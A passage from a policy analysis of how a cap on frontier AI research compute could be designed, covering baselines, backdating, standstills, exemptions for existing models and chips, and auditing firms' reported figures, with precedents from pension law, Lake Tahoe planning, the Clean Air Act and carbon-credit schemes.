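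Regulators should credit a pause even if it followed a firm's own safety failure, as OpenAI's did. A firm that has just had an incident is the one they most want to stop, and refusing credit would give it a reason to carry on. They can punish the failure separately.

A delayed run needs extra care because its compute is used later. If the baseline covered both 2026 and 2027, crediting Anthropic for the postponed run and then counting it again in January would reward the company twice. If the baseline covered only 2027, the delay would raise Anthropic's figure just as a rush would.

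A control date earlier than the pauses avoids most of these difficulties. If regulators counted compute only up to the end of August 2026, OpenAI's pause, Anthropic's delay and any later rush would not affect the firms' baselines. The whiting rule worked this way for owners who stopped fishing after 2003. Pacific Dawn called those owners' quota a windfall, but the purpose of doing the same for AI firms would be to protect those that stopped training out of caution.

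## Closing the gap between announcement and start

A control date can keep a late rush out of the baseline but doesn't stop it, because Leader can still train whatever it likes until the cap starts. Legislators could backdate the cap to a date before the law passed, order a temporary standstill while they write the rules, or start the cap with almost no notice.

### Backdating the start

In the late 1970s, many American employers paid into pension plans shared with other firms. An employer that left such a plan owed money only if the plan collapsed within five years and the federal insurer, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, stepped in. In February 1979, the insurer recommended charging every departing employer its share of the plan's unfunded pensions. This gave employers a reason to leave before Congress acted, so the first bills applied the charge to any employer that left after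 27 February 1979.

In the Senate Finance Committee's *Open Executive Session to Consider S. 1076*, staff called this date controversial, and the Senate moved it to 29 April 1980. The final law kept the April date, five months before the president signed the law. R. A. Gray & Co., an Oregon builder, left its plan on 1 June 1980, before the signing, and was billed $201,359.

Gray argued that charging it for something it did before the law existed violated the constitutional guarantee of due process. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *PBGC v. R. A. Gray & Co* (1984). It held that Congress needed only a rational purpose for applying the law retroactively, and that Congress had one because employers might otherwise have left their pension plans during the long debate over the law.

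The ruling has limits. The U.S. Supreme Court said that backdated laws usually reach back for "short and limited periods", and that one can still be struck down if it is "harsh and oppressive", which it equated with arbitrary and irrational. The justices also thought employers had ample notice, since every proposal before Congress had included a retroactive date, though they doubted that the Constitution required notice.

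Congress can't backdate criminal penalties, because the Constitution's Ex Post Facto Clause forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them. Congress could therefore use a backdated cap to reduce Leader's later allowance or charge it a fee, but not to imprison its managers for a training run that was legal at the time. A fee so large that it amounted to a punishment might also be unconstitutional.

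A month after the Supreme Court upheld the pension charge, Congress cancelled it for employers that had left before the law was signed, and ordered refunds with interest. The Second Circuit's *Long Island Oil Products Co., Inc. v. Local 553 Pension Fund* (1985) shows why. Long Island Oil had sold its business in May 1980. The new owner kept paying into the plan for the same workers, yet the plan billed Long Island Oil for $270,655, so it stood to collect twice. The judges said Congress had recognised that most employers that left in the five months before the law was signed would have left anyway, and that the charge surprised many of them.

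This is weaker evidence against backdating than it looks. If the threat of the charge worked, employers who wanted to avoid it stayed in their plans, and those who left mostly had other reasons. But the episode would also give AI firms reason to doubt a backdated limit. An employer that left in mid-1979, when the bills would have made it pay, never paid anything, and one that left in June 1980 eventually got its money back.

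Backdating also works less well on training than on pensions. A bill for $201,359 can cancel what an employer gained by leaving a pension plan. Reducing Leader's allowance can cancel the extra allowance it gained, but Leader keeps the model it trained.

Ordinary growth would also cause problems. Suppose a bill caps research growth at 50% a year from the day of its publication and deducts any excess from later allowances. Leader is using 100 units of research compute a year on that day, and Congress takes 15 months to pass the bill. If Leader follows Nardo's trend, it will use about 280 units in those months, but the cap would have permitted only 163. Leader would start with a debt of 117 units without having rushed. To avoid the debt, it would have to slow down before knowing whether the bill would pass.

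### Sparing normal activity: British pension savers

On 22 April 2009 the British government announced that from April 2011 it would cut tax relief on pension saving for people with incomes of £150,000 or more. That left them almost two years to pay in as much as they could at the old rate, so the government brought in "anti-forestalling" rules meant to catch only unusual activity. Mondaq (2009) reported that these rules applied from noon that same day, although the details of the main reform were still out for consultation.

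The *Finance Act 2009 Explanatory Notes* (2009) describe a 20% charge on pension saving above a threshold of £20,000 a year, or up to £30,000 for people who had saved irregularly. The charge did not apply to regular contributions that a person was already making before the announcement. Under the £20,000 threshold, someone with no regular pattern who suddenly paid in £50,000 would owe 20% of the £30,000 excess, or £6,000.

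Defining "normal" was difficult. *TAPIA turn off* (Morton and Burgess, 2009) explains that the protected amount depended on the type of pension and that the £20,000 allowance could shrink to nothing. In 2010 Parliament extended the charge to incomes of £130,000, under the heading *Anti-avoidance and revenue protection*. HM Treasury's order, *The Finance Act 2009, Schedule 35 (Special Annual Allowance Charge)* (2010), then ended the charge from the 2011–12 tax year.

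Regulators could similarly let AI firms continue their normal research and penalise only the excess. But a saver's monthly payment is easy to look up, while Leader could claim that almost any rush was growth it had already planned.

### Standstills

A standstill stops nearly everything, so no one has to decide what level of activity is normal. Towns often freeze building while they rewrite their planning rules, because owners who expect stricter rules will otherwise rush to build before the rules change.

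Runoff from new development was feeding algae and clouding the water at Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada. In December 1980 the two states gave a joint planning agency 18 months to write environmental standards and another year to write a plan. In the meantime they banned new subdivisions and apartment buildings, and limited each town and county to as many permits a year as it had granted in 1978. The agency soon decided it couldn't meet the deadlines, and it stopped nearly all building on the most sensitive land from August 1981 to April 1984. It adopted its own first ban in June 1981, two months before the ban took effect, which gave owners a short time to rush.

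Landowners sued, claiming the government owed them compensation for the 32 months. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that a temporary ban on all use of land does not automatically require compensation. Judges have to look at the circumstances, including the length of the ban and what owners could reasonably have expected. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that if governments had to pay for every delay, some would rush their planning or give up moratoria, and owners would then hurry to build before a plan was ready. He also acknowledged that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism".

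The ruling does not establish that 32 months is generally acceptable. The owners had not appealed the trial judge's finding against them under the circumstances test. The judge based that finding partly on the fact that people around Tahoe typically waited 25 years after buying a lot to build on it.

An AI firm would have a stronger complaint about a long ban than a landowner would. Stevens pointed out that land recovers its value when a ban ends. But chips become outdated, and on Nardo's trend, research compute grows more than twentyfold in 32 months. Still, a firm that may serve customers during the ban has not lost all use of its property.

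Standstills also tend to last longer than planned. The agency initially set its second ban at 90 days, but it lasted eight months. California then challenged the finished plan in court, and the resulting order blocked building until 1987. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, put the total at almost six years and noted that California's statute limits such freezes to two years.

### The AI Futures Project's stopgap

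The AI Futures Project has designed a standstill for AI. Until longer-term rules are ready, companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. Auditors would not need to judge whether a piece of research was dangerous, because all research on a company's chips would break the rule.

A company could try to get around this by paying an outside firm to generate training data with its model, or by saving customers' conversations to train on later. The project would have companies agree to do neither under its longer-term minimum on outside service, and the same promises would suit the stopgap. Companies could still use data generated before the pause, and their engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run models. The rule would also stop safety research that needs the company's compute. The project would like to exempt some of this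 research, but expects it to be hard to tell safety research from capabilities research.

Customers might not want all that compute at first. In Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, serving customers takes 19% of the company's compute, so it would have to expand its service more than fivefold overnight. Some chips would probably sit idle for a while, even though AI firms are short of capacity and lower prices would attract more use.

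The stopgap helps a growth cap by preventing Leader from adding to its research while regulators argue over the rules. But it also cuts every firm's research compute to roughly zero, so the baseline period has to end before the stopgap begins.

The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could require pacing with "essentially no further preparation". A commenter on its post replied that no existing statute gives anyone the power to do this. The commenter estimated that an agency needs 12 to 24 months to write a rule and take public comments, and that getting from the first bill to an enforceable rule would take four to six years. Another commenter answered that Congress passed emergency laws within days after the September 11 attacks and during the Covid-19 pandemic.

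Both may be right about different laws. Congress could pass a short standstill within days of a frightening incident, but nobody could write the accounting rules for a growth cap that quickly.

### Starting with little notice

If a growth cap started within days of its announcement, Leader would have time to move some chips from customers to research, but not to buy more. Due process would probably not prevent such a quick start. In the Gray case, the justices doubted that a backdated law would be invalid for lack of notice even if Congress passed it as a last-minute addition to another bill.

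The main drawback of short notice is that it lets through mistakes that consultation would have caught. At Tahoe, the landowners' association still spoke at every public hearing on the plan while the moratorium was in force. AI firms would have many comments on rented chips, failed runs and the conversion of one type of chip to another.

If a hurried rule left out rented chips that Leader used for a fifth of its research, every later allowance would be 20% too low, putting Leader more than six months behind under a 50% cap. Regulators could later correct the figure and give back the missing units, but Leader would not recover the lost time.

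A standstill doesn't use a baseline, so it can start on the day regulators announce it with much less risk of this kind. They can then consult on the cap for months without giving firms a chance to rush.

### A timetable for a US cap

The timetable below combines these tools for a hypothetical bill. It allows 15 months for Congress, the time the commenter says the Dodd-Frank Act took after the 2008 financial crisis, and 12 months for the regulator. It assumes the president is willing to sign.

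The bill takes its baseline from the year to August 2026 and multiplies every firm's figure by the same published factor. Leader thinks there is a 25% chance that Congress will switch to a current baseline. Leader puts the chance of a cap at 20% when the bill appears and 60% once one chamber has passed it. As before, one extra unit in the baseline is worth $238 million to Leader at the lower value of permission if the cap is certain.

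| Date | Step | What Leader could still gain by rushing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Sponsors publish the bill | Any model it finishes, plus an expected $12 million of allowance per extra unit |
| 1 December 2027 | One chamber passes the bill | Any model it finishes, plus an expected $36 million of allowance per extra unit |
| 1 June 2028 | The president signs, and the standstill starts the same day | Nothing, because research on its chips is now illegal |
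| 1 September 2028 | The regulator publishes draft rules for comment | Nothing from computing, though it can lobby over definitions |
| 1 March 2029 | The regulator issues final rules and firms submit their baseline figures | Nothing from computing, though a false figure would raise its allowance |
| 1 June 2029 | The standstill ends and the first compliance period begins | Only what the updating rule gives it for using up its allowance |

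The incentive to rush is strongest just before the president signs, when the cap looks likely but Congress can still change the baseline. Congress could weaken that incentive by backdating the 50% limit to December 2027 and deducting any excess from the first allowance. That would backdate the limit by six months, close to the five months in the Gray case, whereas a March 2027 date would backdate it by 15 months. The December date would also penalize ordinary growth less. A firm computing at 100 units a year in December 2027 and following Nardo's trend would build up a debt of about 12 units by June. Leader would still keep a model it finished in May.

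Without the standstill, Leader's research could more than triple between June 2028 and June 2029. Extending the standstill beyond a year would be risky, because Stevens's scepticism would begin to apply. The AI Futures Project also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. But if the standstill expired after a year, firms could escape all limits by suing to delay the final rules. The statute should therefore contain a rough provisional cap that starts automatically in June 2029 if the rules are late.

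### An international agreement

A treaty takes longer because governments have to agree on its terms, and each must then bind its own firms. The Montreal Protocol took effect more than 15 months after countries signed it, and China accepted the Kigali Amendment more than four years after its adoption. During such a gap, a government may have no law to stop a rush, or may quietly welcome a rush that raises its national baseline. Nobody can charge a foreign government retroactively unless it has agreed to pay.

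A stopgap is also harder to arrange between rival countries. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with wide access to the companies would be enough within one country. The United States and China would find it harder to agree on auditors, and each would worry that the other had hidden chips. The project suggests that without preparation, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. With preparation, they could instead modify data centres so that the chips can only serve customers.

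The project would begin with domestic rules and extend them to other countries later, which could distort a treaty's baseline. If American firms stopped research at the start of June 2028 and a later treaty used 2028 as its baseline year, they would get credit for five months of research, while Chinese firms would get credit for twelve and could rush in the last seven. The United States would therefore want a baseline that ended before its standstill began. If Chinese firms were growing faster by then, China would have the same reason to refuse as India had in the HFC talks.

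## Exempting models, chips and data that already exist

If the baseline comes from a past year, Leader can't raise its allowance by rushing. It may still rush if the rule exempts things that already exist. A model that finishes training the day before a cap starts could escape limits that would apply to an identical model finished a day later. Regulators also have to choose whether to exempt existing chips and training data.

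### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

The best-known precedent is the US Clean Air Act. From the 1970s, federal standards required new coal plants to limit their sulphur dioxide emissions, often with expensive equipment called scrubbers. Existing plants were exempt unless their owners substantially modified them.

This made an old plant worth keeping. Suppose it produces electricity for $40 a megawatt-hour, and a modern replacement could do so for $35 but would need a scrubber that adds $10. The owner keeps the old plant, although replacing it would save fuel and reduce pollution. Economists who studied American utilities generally found that the rules kept old plants running longer, but they agreed less about how much extra pollution resulted. Utilities also had other reasons to delay building at the time, such as high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand.

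The owners could reasonably reply that they had built their plants under the law at the time, and that a scrubber costs more to add later than to include in the design. But the exemption left many of the dirtiest plants without a national sulphur limit until the Acid Rain Program took effect in 1995. It also gave owners a reason to renovate in small steps, since a substantial modification would end it, and they fought the government in court for years over what counted as routine maintenance.

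An AI firm would not keep a model in service for forty years, but it might well upgrade an existing one, because developers often train a model further instead of starting again.

### The EU's two-year exemption

Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have until 2 August 2027 to comply if they were on the market before 2 August 2025. Later models must comply from the start. The same article exempts most high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, if they are already on the market when their rules begin. These systems come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, which is closer to how American law treats existing power plants.

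A developer that released a model on 1 August 2025 got two more years to comply than if it had waited a day. In practice it gained less, because under the Act as adopted the European Commission couldn't fine model developers until August 2026. Nobody appears to have shown that any developer moved a release to beat the date. This would be hard to show, since leading firms were releasing new models every few months anyway.

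The Act's heaviest duties for these models apply above 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of new models passing fixed compute thresholds will grow each year, so by 2027 the exempt models should be a small minority of those above the threshold. Most of them will also be obsolete, since the two-year exemption covers most of a frontier model's useful life.

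### Finished models under a waiting period

An existing model can still do harm under a rule on AI research, because it can help build new models. METR, an independent evaluator, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (range 1.3 to 3 times), according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. If that is roughly right, a firm would have a strong incentive to keep using its newest model for research.

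Before the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule for models used in research started, a firm would try to stockpile finished models. Suppose the rule starts on 1 January and Leader has a model due on 1 February, which it could not use for research until 1 November. If Leader finishes it on 31 December instead, the result depends on the exemption:

- With no exemption, Leader can use the model from the end of September, about a month sooner than otherwise.
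- If the rule exempts existing models, Leader can use it from the first day, ten months sooner.

With the exemption, a one-month rush gains Leader ten months. The gain can't be longer, because the model would have become old enough by the end of September anyway. But whatever Leader built with the model in the meantime would last.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would limit the benefit of an exemption to that period plus the length of the rush. Under Anthropic's voluntary wait, the period would be 14 days. But a firm may already have finished models that the public hasn't seen. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. If the wait starts when training ends, a model held back for four months has completed a 90-day wait before anyone outside the firm can use it. Regulators could start the wait at public release instead,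 but that would give firms a reason to release models before they were safe.

Two attempts to model the waiting period suggest that existing models would do most of the research while new ones were held back. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much the wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 60-day wait delays it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are that short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

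*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives similar figures from the project itself. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland says these figures are highly uncertain and calls the assumptions generous, since they apply the wait from January 2027 to every small improvement in a model. Exempting the newest model at the start would remove the first wait and so shorten an already modest delay.

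Firms could also avoid the wait by improving models in small steps. Anthropic's commitment, as Häggström quotes it, covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", and a minor update might not qualify. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait. Suppose an improvement of 5% triggers the wait and Leader makes five updates of 4% each. If regulators compare each update with the one before, Leader gains 22% without waiting. Under annawang's comparison, the second update triggers the wait because the combined improvement is about 8%.

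Under annawang's preferred rule, the waiting period starts when the developer files a hash of the model with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Even a little more training produces a different hash, so each version needs its own waiting period. annawang also describes a looser variant, in which filing a sufficiently similar earlier version can start the waiting period. Under that variant, Leader would file a half-trained model as early as possible and keep training it during the wait.

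Regulators could also record the hash of every exempt model on the day the rule starts, and limit the exemption to those exact weights, excluding anything trained from them. This would prevent a firm from upgrading an exempt model in small steps while keeping the exemption, as the power companies did with their plants.

A freeze would remove the deadline. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a freeze as a fixed capability level above which no model may help with AI research. Models below that level are allowed no matter when they were made, so firms gain nothing by finishing them early. The AI Futures Project thinks a permanent freeze in one country would be feasible only at a fairly high level, so current models could still do a lot of research. If politics were no obstacle, elifland and romeo would combine a waiting period or freeze with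 a cap on research compute. The cap would slow research immediately, while the old models are still nearly as good as the new ones.

### Data generated before a pause

AI developers use their models to write and select training data for later models, which takes a lot of compute. Once the data exists, a firm can train on it without using that compute again. This is why the AI Futures Project worries that firms would stockpile data before a pause.

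Suppose a growth cap gives Leader an allowance of 150 units in year 1, and Leader would normally use a fifth of that, or 30 units, to generate data. If it generates all the data before the cap starts, it has 150 units for everything else instead of 120, or 25% more. The advantage ends in year 2, when Leader needs new data, unless it stockpiled two years' worth. The data stockpiled for year 2 would probably be less useful than data generated that year with a better model. A firm that stopped training completely during a pause would get no benefit from its data until the pause ended.

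Stockpiled data is more useful under a waiting period. If Leader knows that it will soon have to stop using its newest model for research, it can run the model day and night beforehand and train on the output for months afterward. The model would technically have stopped helping with research when the rule began, so regulators would have to decide whether training on its stored output counts as help.

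Larsen and Dean propose records that would reveal some of this. They count generating and filtering data as capabilities research, and their logs would list the data each research job uses. The logs would also show when a customer's conversations feed into training, which accounts for 2% of compute in their sample disclosure. But these records wouldn't exist for data from before the rule. On the first day, regulators could ask firms for an inventory with a hash of each dataset. When a firm first trains on one of those datasets, regulators could deduct the compute that went into it from the firm's allowance. Leader would still have the data early, but the 30 units would now count against its cap.

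A firm could leave datasets off the inventory, and a few files are much easier to hide than a data centre. Counting any data with no recorded origin at a deliberately high rate would give regulators a better chance of noticing the omission.

### Chips without monitoring

An exemption for existing chips would matter most if a rule required monitoring devices in data centres. The AI Futures Project suggests developing hardware that records network traffic, so that inspectors can check what the chips are doing. If only new chips needed this hardware, firms would keep their old chips running longer, much as utilities kept their old plants.

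Exempt chips' share of computing power shrinks quickly while the industry grows. If Leader's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold each year, in line with Epoch AI's figures for chip sales, and it scrapped none, the exempt chips would provide 40% of its computing power after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three.

But Leader can choose which chips to use for research and which to use for customers. Capabilities research takes 64% of compute in Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, so by serving customers on the monitored chips, Leader could hide nearly two thirds of its research from inspectors after one year, and a quarter of it after two years. Chinese firms' purchases of equipment before export controls suggest that some companies would also buy extra chips before the deadline. An exemption for chips should therefore last only as long as it takes to install the devices, and the firm should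 have to use exempt chips for customers until then.

### Three treatments of one exempt model

Suppose a cap limits the total training compute behind any one model. The limit is 2 × 10^26 FLOP in year 1 and rises by 50% a year. Leader finishes a model of 6 × 10^26 FLOP just before the cap starts, and regulators consider three ways of treating it:

- A full exemption means that compute from before the start never counts, so Leader can train the old model further by the whole of each year's limit.
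- An expiring exemption works the same way for two years, after which all the compute counts.
- If regulators count earlier compute, Leader can keep using the old model unchanged, but any model built on it starts with 6 × 10^26 FLOP already on its account.

The table shows the largest model that Leader could lawfully use in each year, in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| Treatment | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
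|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Full exemption | 8 | 9 | 10.5 | 12.75 |
| Exemption for two years | 8 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Earlier compute counts | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.75 |

Without an exemption, Leader would have to withdraw its model until year 4, when the limit passes 6. Customers who depend on the model would suffer, and Leader could fairly say that training it was legal.

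A full exemption gives Leader a model four times the limit in year 1. Unlike the gain from an inflated baseline, this lead shrinks over time, because the exempt compute stays at 6 while the limit grows. Leader's largest model is 1.9 times the limit in year 4 and only 8% above it in year 10. This later decline does little to reduce the risk if the earliest years are the most dangerous.

The expiring exemption is weaker than it looks. At the end of year 2, Leader would have to withdraw a model of size 9 and fall back to one half the size. By then many businesses would rely on the larger model and would join Leader in lobbying for an extension. Leader would also have had two years to use the larger model for research.

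Counting earlier compute seems the best of the three options. Customers keep the model they have, and Leader can't build on it until year 4. Leader still has a reason to rush, because it gets three years' use of a model that would have been illegal if finished a day later. Regulators could weaken that incentive by letting the old model serve customers but not help with AI research.

In year 3, Leader could also train a new model of 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP from scratch on text generated by the exempt model. A rule based only on the origin of the weights would allow this. If regulators used Nardo's footprint measure and included models that supplied data, the new model's total would be 10.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the limit. But a tiny model that a student trained on a few pages of the same text would then have a footprint of more than 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Regulators could count the old model in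 full only when its output makes up more than, say, 5% of the training data, but they would then have to check where the rest of the data came from.

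## Checking the starting figures that firms report

Using a past year as the baseline keeps Leader from gaining allowance through a rush, but the regulator must still determine how much research compute Leader used that year, and most of the records are Leader's own. In the timetable for a US cap, Leader submits its figure in March 2029. The cap is certain by then, so each overstated unit the regulator accepts is worth $238 million to Leader, even at the lower value of permission.

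Carbon markets have also had inflated starting figures. One market paid chemical plants for cutting emissions below a baseline drawn from the plants' own records. Another gave out free emission permits based on figures that companies had compiled hastily. The comparison with AI is loose, because a chemical plant makes one main product and one main waste gas, whereas an AI firm can switch the same chip between research and serving customers within a day.

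### Credits for destroying a waste gas

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let rich countries meet part of their targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, by paying for emission cuts in developing countries. A project earned one credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, by which its emissions fell below a baseline. The baseline was the regulators' estimate of what the project would have emitted without the credits. A project could earn more credits by emitting less or by getting a higher baseline.

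The most controversial projects were at plants making HCFC-22, one of the refrigerants that the ozone treaties limit. The process also produces a waste gas, HFC-23, which plants in developing countries used to release into the air. The arithmetic for 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 was roughly this:

- The plant also produces about 3 tonnes of HFC-23.
- The CDM counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying 3 tonnes earned 35,100 credits.
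- At €10 a credit, those were worth €351,000.
- The HCFC-22 itself sold for about €160,000 in late 2005, and destroying the waste cost about €9,000.

In this example, the credits for destroying the waste HFC-23 were worth more than twice as much as the HCFC-22 itself. China began taxing the credit revenue at 65% in 2005 (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016, *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*). Even after that tax, the credits would have brought in about three quarters as much as the HCFC-22.

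A plant might therefore make HCFC-22 that nobody wanted, just to earn credits for destroying the waste. The CDM's board ordered a review of the rules in September 2004, according to the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC 2005), and the revised rules set two limits. A plant could earn credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest annual level in 2000–2004. Its waste rate, in tonnes of HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22, counted only up to 3% or its lowest annual rate in those years, whichever was lower. A plant with a highest output of 10,000 tonnes and a lowest waste rate of 2.5% could earn credits for destroying at most 250 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, or 2.9 million credits. The rules also excluded plants that hadn't operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, so nobody could build a new plant for the credits.

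Both limits depended on what plants did up to the end of 2004, but plants could have known about the scheme from 2003. Munnings and colleagues cite work by Wara as evidence that some plants responded by making more HCFC-22 or letting their waste rates rise. Output at the participating plants grew by about 50% late in the baseline period, whereas analysts had forecast 33% growth for the industry in developing countries. This is suggestive, but it wasn't possible to tell from the public data whether the plants raised output to earn credits or to meet demand.

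### Waste rates that followed the crediting rules

The plants' behaviour after the credits began is better evidence. *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), by the campaign group CDM Watch, analysed 163 monitoring reports from the plants. Waste rates had varied a lot before the scheme, but once plants could earn credits, most ran at the highest rate that counted towards them, or just above it.

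Two plants reached their output limits early and couldn't earn credits for a while, and both then produced much less waste. The lowest baseline rate at one of them, in Changshu, China, was 1.64%. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, written by the board's technical advisers, confirms that this plant averaged 1.1% over five months from December 2008, at normal output. If it could have run at 1.1% all along, a third of its credits paid for waste it could have avoided.

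The rules also affected when plants produced. The panel found that twelve plants stopped producing when they reached their limit for the year. CDM Watch describes one that shut down in April 2008 and started again on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year.

Schneider reached the same conclusions in the journal article *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011). Plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it, and the CDM's rules appeared to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made. Schneider also used data from the registered projects, so the article supports CDM Watch's reading of the figures without adding independent measurements.

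The plants had some points in their favour. Two plants are a small sample, and the panel noted that the waste rate also depends on how hard a plant is running and on the age of its catalyst, and that a plant loses valuable fluorine in its waste. Some plants destroyed gas above their limits and earned nothing for it. The World Bank, which had invested in the credits, defended the rules on its website, but EIA (2010), the campaign group that had also criticised the HCFC baselines, accused the bank of ignoring the evidence. Years earlier, the chemical company DuPont had argued for limits of about 1.3%, the waste rate at its American plant. Project developers replied that their plants couldn't match it, which is hard to believe for at least one plant, given the 1.1% at Changshu.

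Munnings and colleagues accept that plants could inflate their baselines but doubt that this increased emissions overall. The rules fixed each plant's baseline while demand for HCFC-22 was growing, so plants also made real cuts that earned no credits. In the middle scenario for 12 plants from 2006 to 2013, these uncredited cuts came to 5,941 tonnes of HFC-23, almost exactly offsetting the 5,926 tonnes that earned credits without a real cut.

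That result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Other rates give results from a net increase of 7,977 tonnes to a net decrease of 34,000. The middle rate was one expert's suggestion, and the method projects each plant's waste forward from 2002, which gives little weight to the evidence that plants could run more cleanly. But the general point applies to AI, where a growth cap much tighter than ordinary growth may slow the industry even if some firms inflate their baselines. Those firms would still be allowed more than the firms that didn't.

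Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argues that even a regulator who knew the right baseline would have had trouble. Even if the board knows that a plant is making gas only for the credits, once the plant is producing, the board can only pay for the gas to be destroyed or let the plant release it. It will pay, and the plant can predict this. An AI regulator is in a better position, because cutting the allowance of a firm that lied reduces the firm's research, which is the purpose of the cap. The threat to do so might still not be credible if the government depends on Leader or wants it to stay ahead of Chinese rivals.

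The CDM's board suspended the rules in 2010, when these projects had received 52% of all credits issued. According to CDM Watch (2011), the CDM Methodologies Panel then proposed lowering the maximum waste rate that counted from 3% to 1% or 1.4%. The panel's *Approaches for AM0001* discusses a compromise in which companies could use a higher rate, such as 1.2%, if they also destroyed the waste from production lines that earned no credits. The next version of the rules used 1%. By then the change mattered less, because New Zealand stopped companies in its carbon market from using the credits in December 2012, and the European Union did the same in April 2013.

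A plant can't raise a fixed benchmark rate of 1% by running badly. AI regulators have no similar benchmark, because nobody can say how much research compute a firm should have used.

### Looser limits in Russia

The Kyoto Protocol also had a scheme called Joint Implementation, for projects in industrialised countries. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that the amount of waste gas at two Russian plants rose dramatically between 2008, when the plants began earning credits, and 2013. The increases reached unprecedented levels once the plants could earn credits for extra waste.

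Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* reports that one plant's waste rate for another potent gas, sulphur hexafluoride, rose from a historical 2% to 16.9%. An old catalyst might explain a small rise but is unlikely to explain an eightfold increase. Four Russian plants earned 54 million credits, of which Schneider estimated that 28 to 33 million were excess.

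National governments oversaw 97% of Joint Implementation projects, and Russia and Ukraine had no process for investigating suspicious ones, according to Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*. A senior member of the scheme's international committee recommended that countries supervise it together. An AI treaty would need similar joint supervision, because each government would benefit from accepting inflated figures from its own firms.

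Measurements of the air were one check that didn't rely on company records. Between 2005 and 2010, HFC-23 emissions fell by about as much as the CDM projects reported, so those plants really were destroying the gas. In later years, measured global emissions rose while official reports implied they had almost stopped. A physical measurement can expose a false report, but it can't show how much gas a plant would have made without the credits. Similarly, electricity meters at a data centre can show that Leader ran its chips, but not that it had a good reason to.

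### Hurried company data in the European carbon market

The European Union's carbon market opened in January 2005. Each power station or factory it covered had to hand in one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted, and governments gave away nearly all the permits, mostly based on past emissions. Many governments had never collected reliable figures for individual plants and had little time to do so, so they asked the companies for the figures. The companies knew that reporting higher emissions would probably bring them more free permits.

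The first verified figures came out in spring 2006 and showed that emissions in 2005 had been a few per cent lower than the number of permits. Within days, the price of a permit roughly halved from around €30. By the end of 2007 it was close to zero, because companies couldn't carry permits from the first phase into the second.

Companies can end up with surplus permits without having inflated their figures. They may have cut emissions because permits were valuable, had a mild winter, or grown less than governments expected. To separate these causes, economists used earlier trends and economic growth to estimate what emissions would have been without the market. Suppose a government gives out 104 permits and the plants that receive them emit 100 tonnes. If the plants would have emitted 102 tonnes without the market, two of the four spare permits reflect a real cut and the other two were surplus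 from the start.

The earlier trend comes partly from the companies' own figures. If those were 2% too high, the estimate of 102 should have been 100, and there was no real cut. Economists who studied the first phase generally concluded that governments had issued too many permits and that companies had made some real cuts, but they couldn't measure either amount precisely. Governments had also deliberately treated industries that faced foreign competition more generously than power stations, so a surplus present from the start did not always result from a false figure.

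Regulators had verified data from 2005 onwards, and the European Commission used it to tighten the limits for the second phase. An AI regulator could likewise issue provisional baselines and correct them later. It should correct them by rechecking the original year's records. If it used a later year's compute instead, Leader would have a reason to keep its use high in that year.

### Ways to raise a reported compute figure

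Leader could overstate its research compute in several ways. The table pairs each with a check.

| What Leader could do | How auditors could check | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invent chip-hours | Compare the total with chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use | Real chip-hours under the wrong label |
| Label customer service as research | Match job records to customers' bills and traffic | Jobs that serve both purposes, such as customer conversations that Leader also trains on |
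| Count idle chips as busy | Compare job records with power readings for each rack of chips | Chips that Leader kept busy with junk |
| Run pointless experiments | Look in the job records for who requested each run and who used the results | Useless runs with a plausible purpose |
| Count operations in a less precise number format at full value | Convert every job to hours on one standard chip | Errors in the conversion rates |
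| Include an affiliate's chips, or rented chips that another firm also reports | Compare cloud bills with the other firm's report | Swaps and free use that leave no bill |

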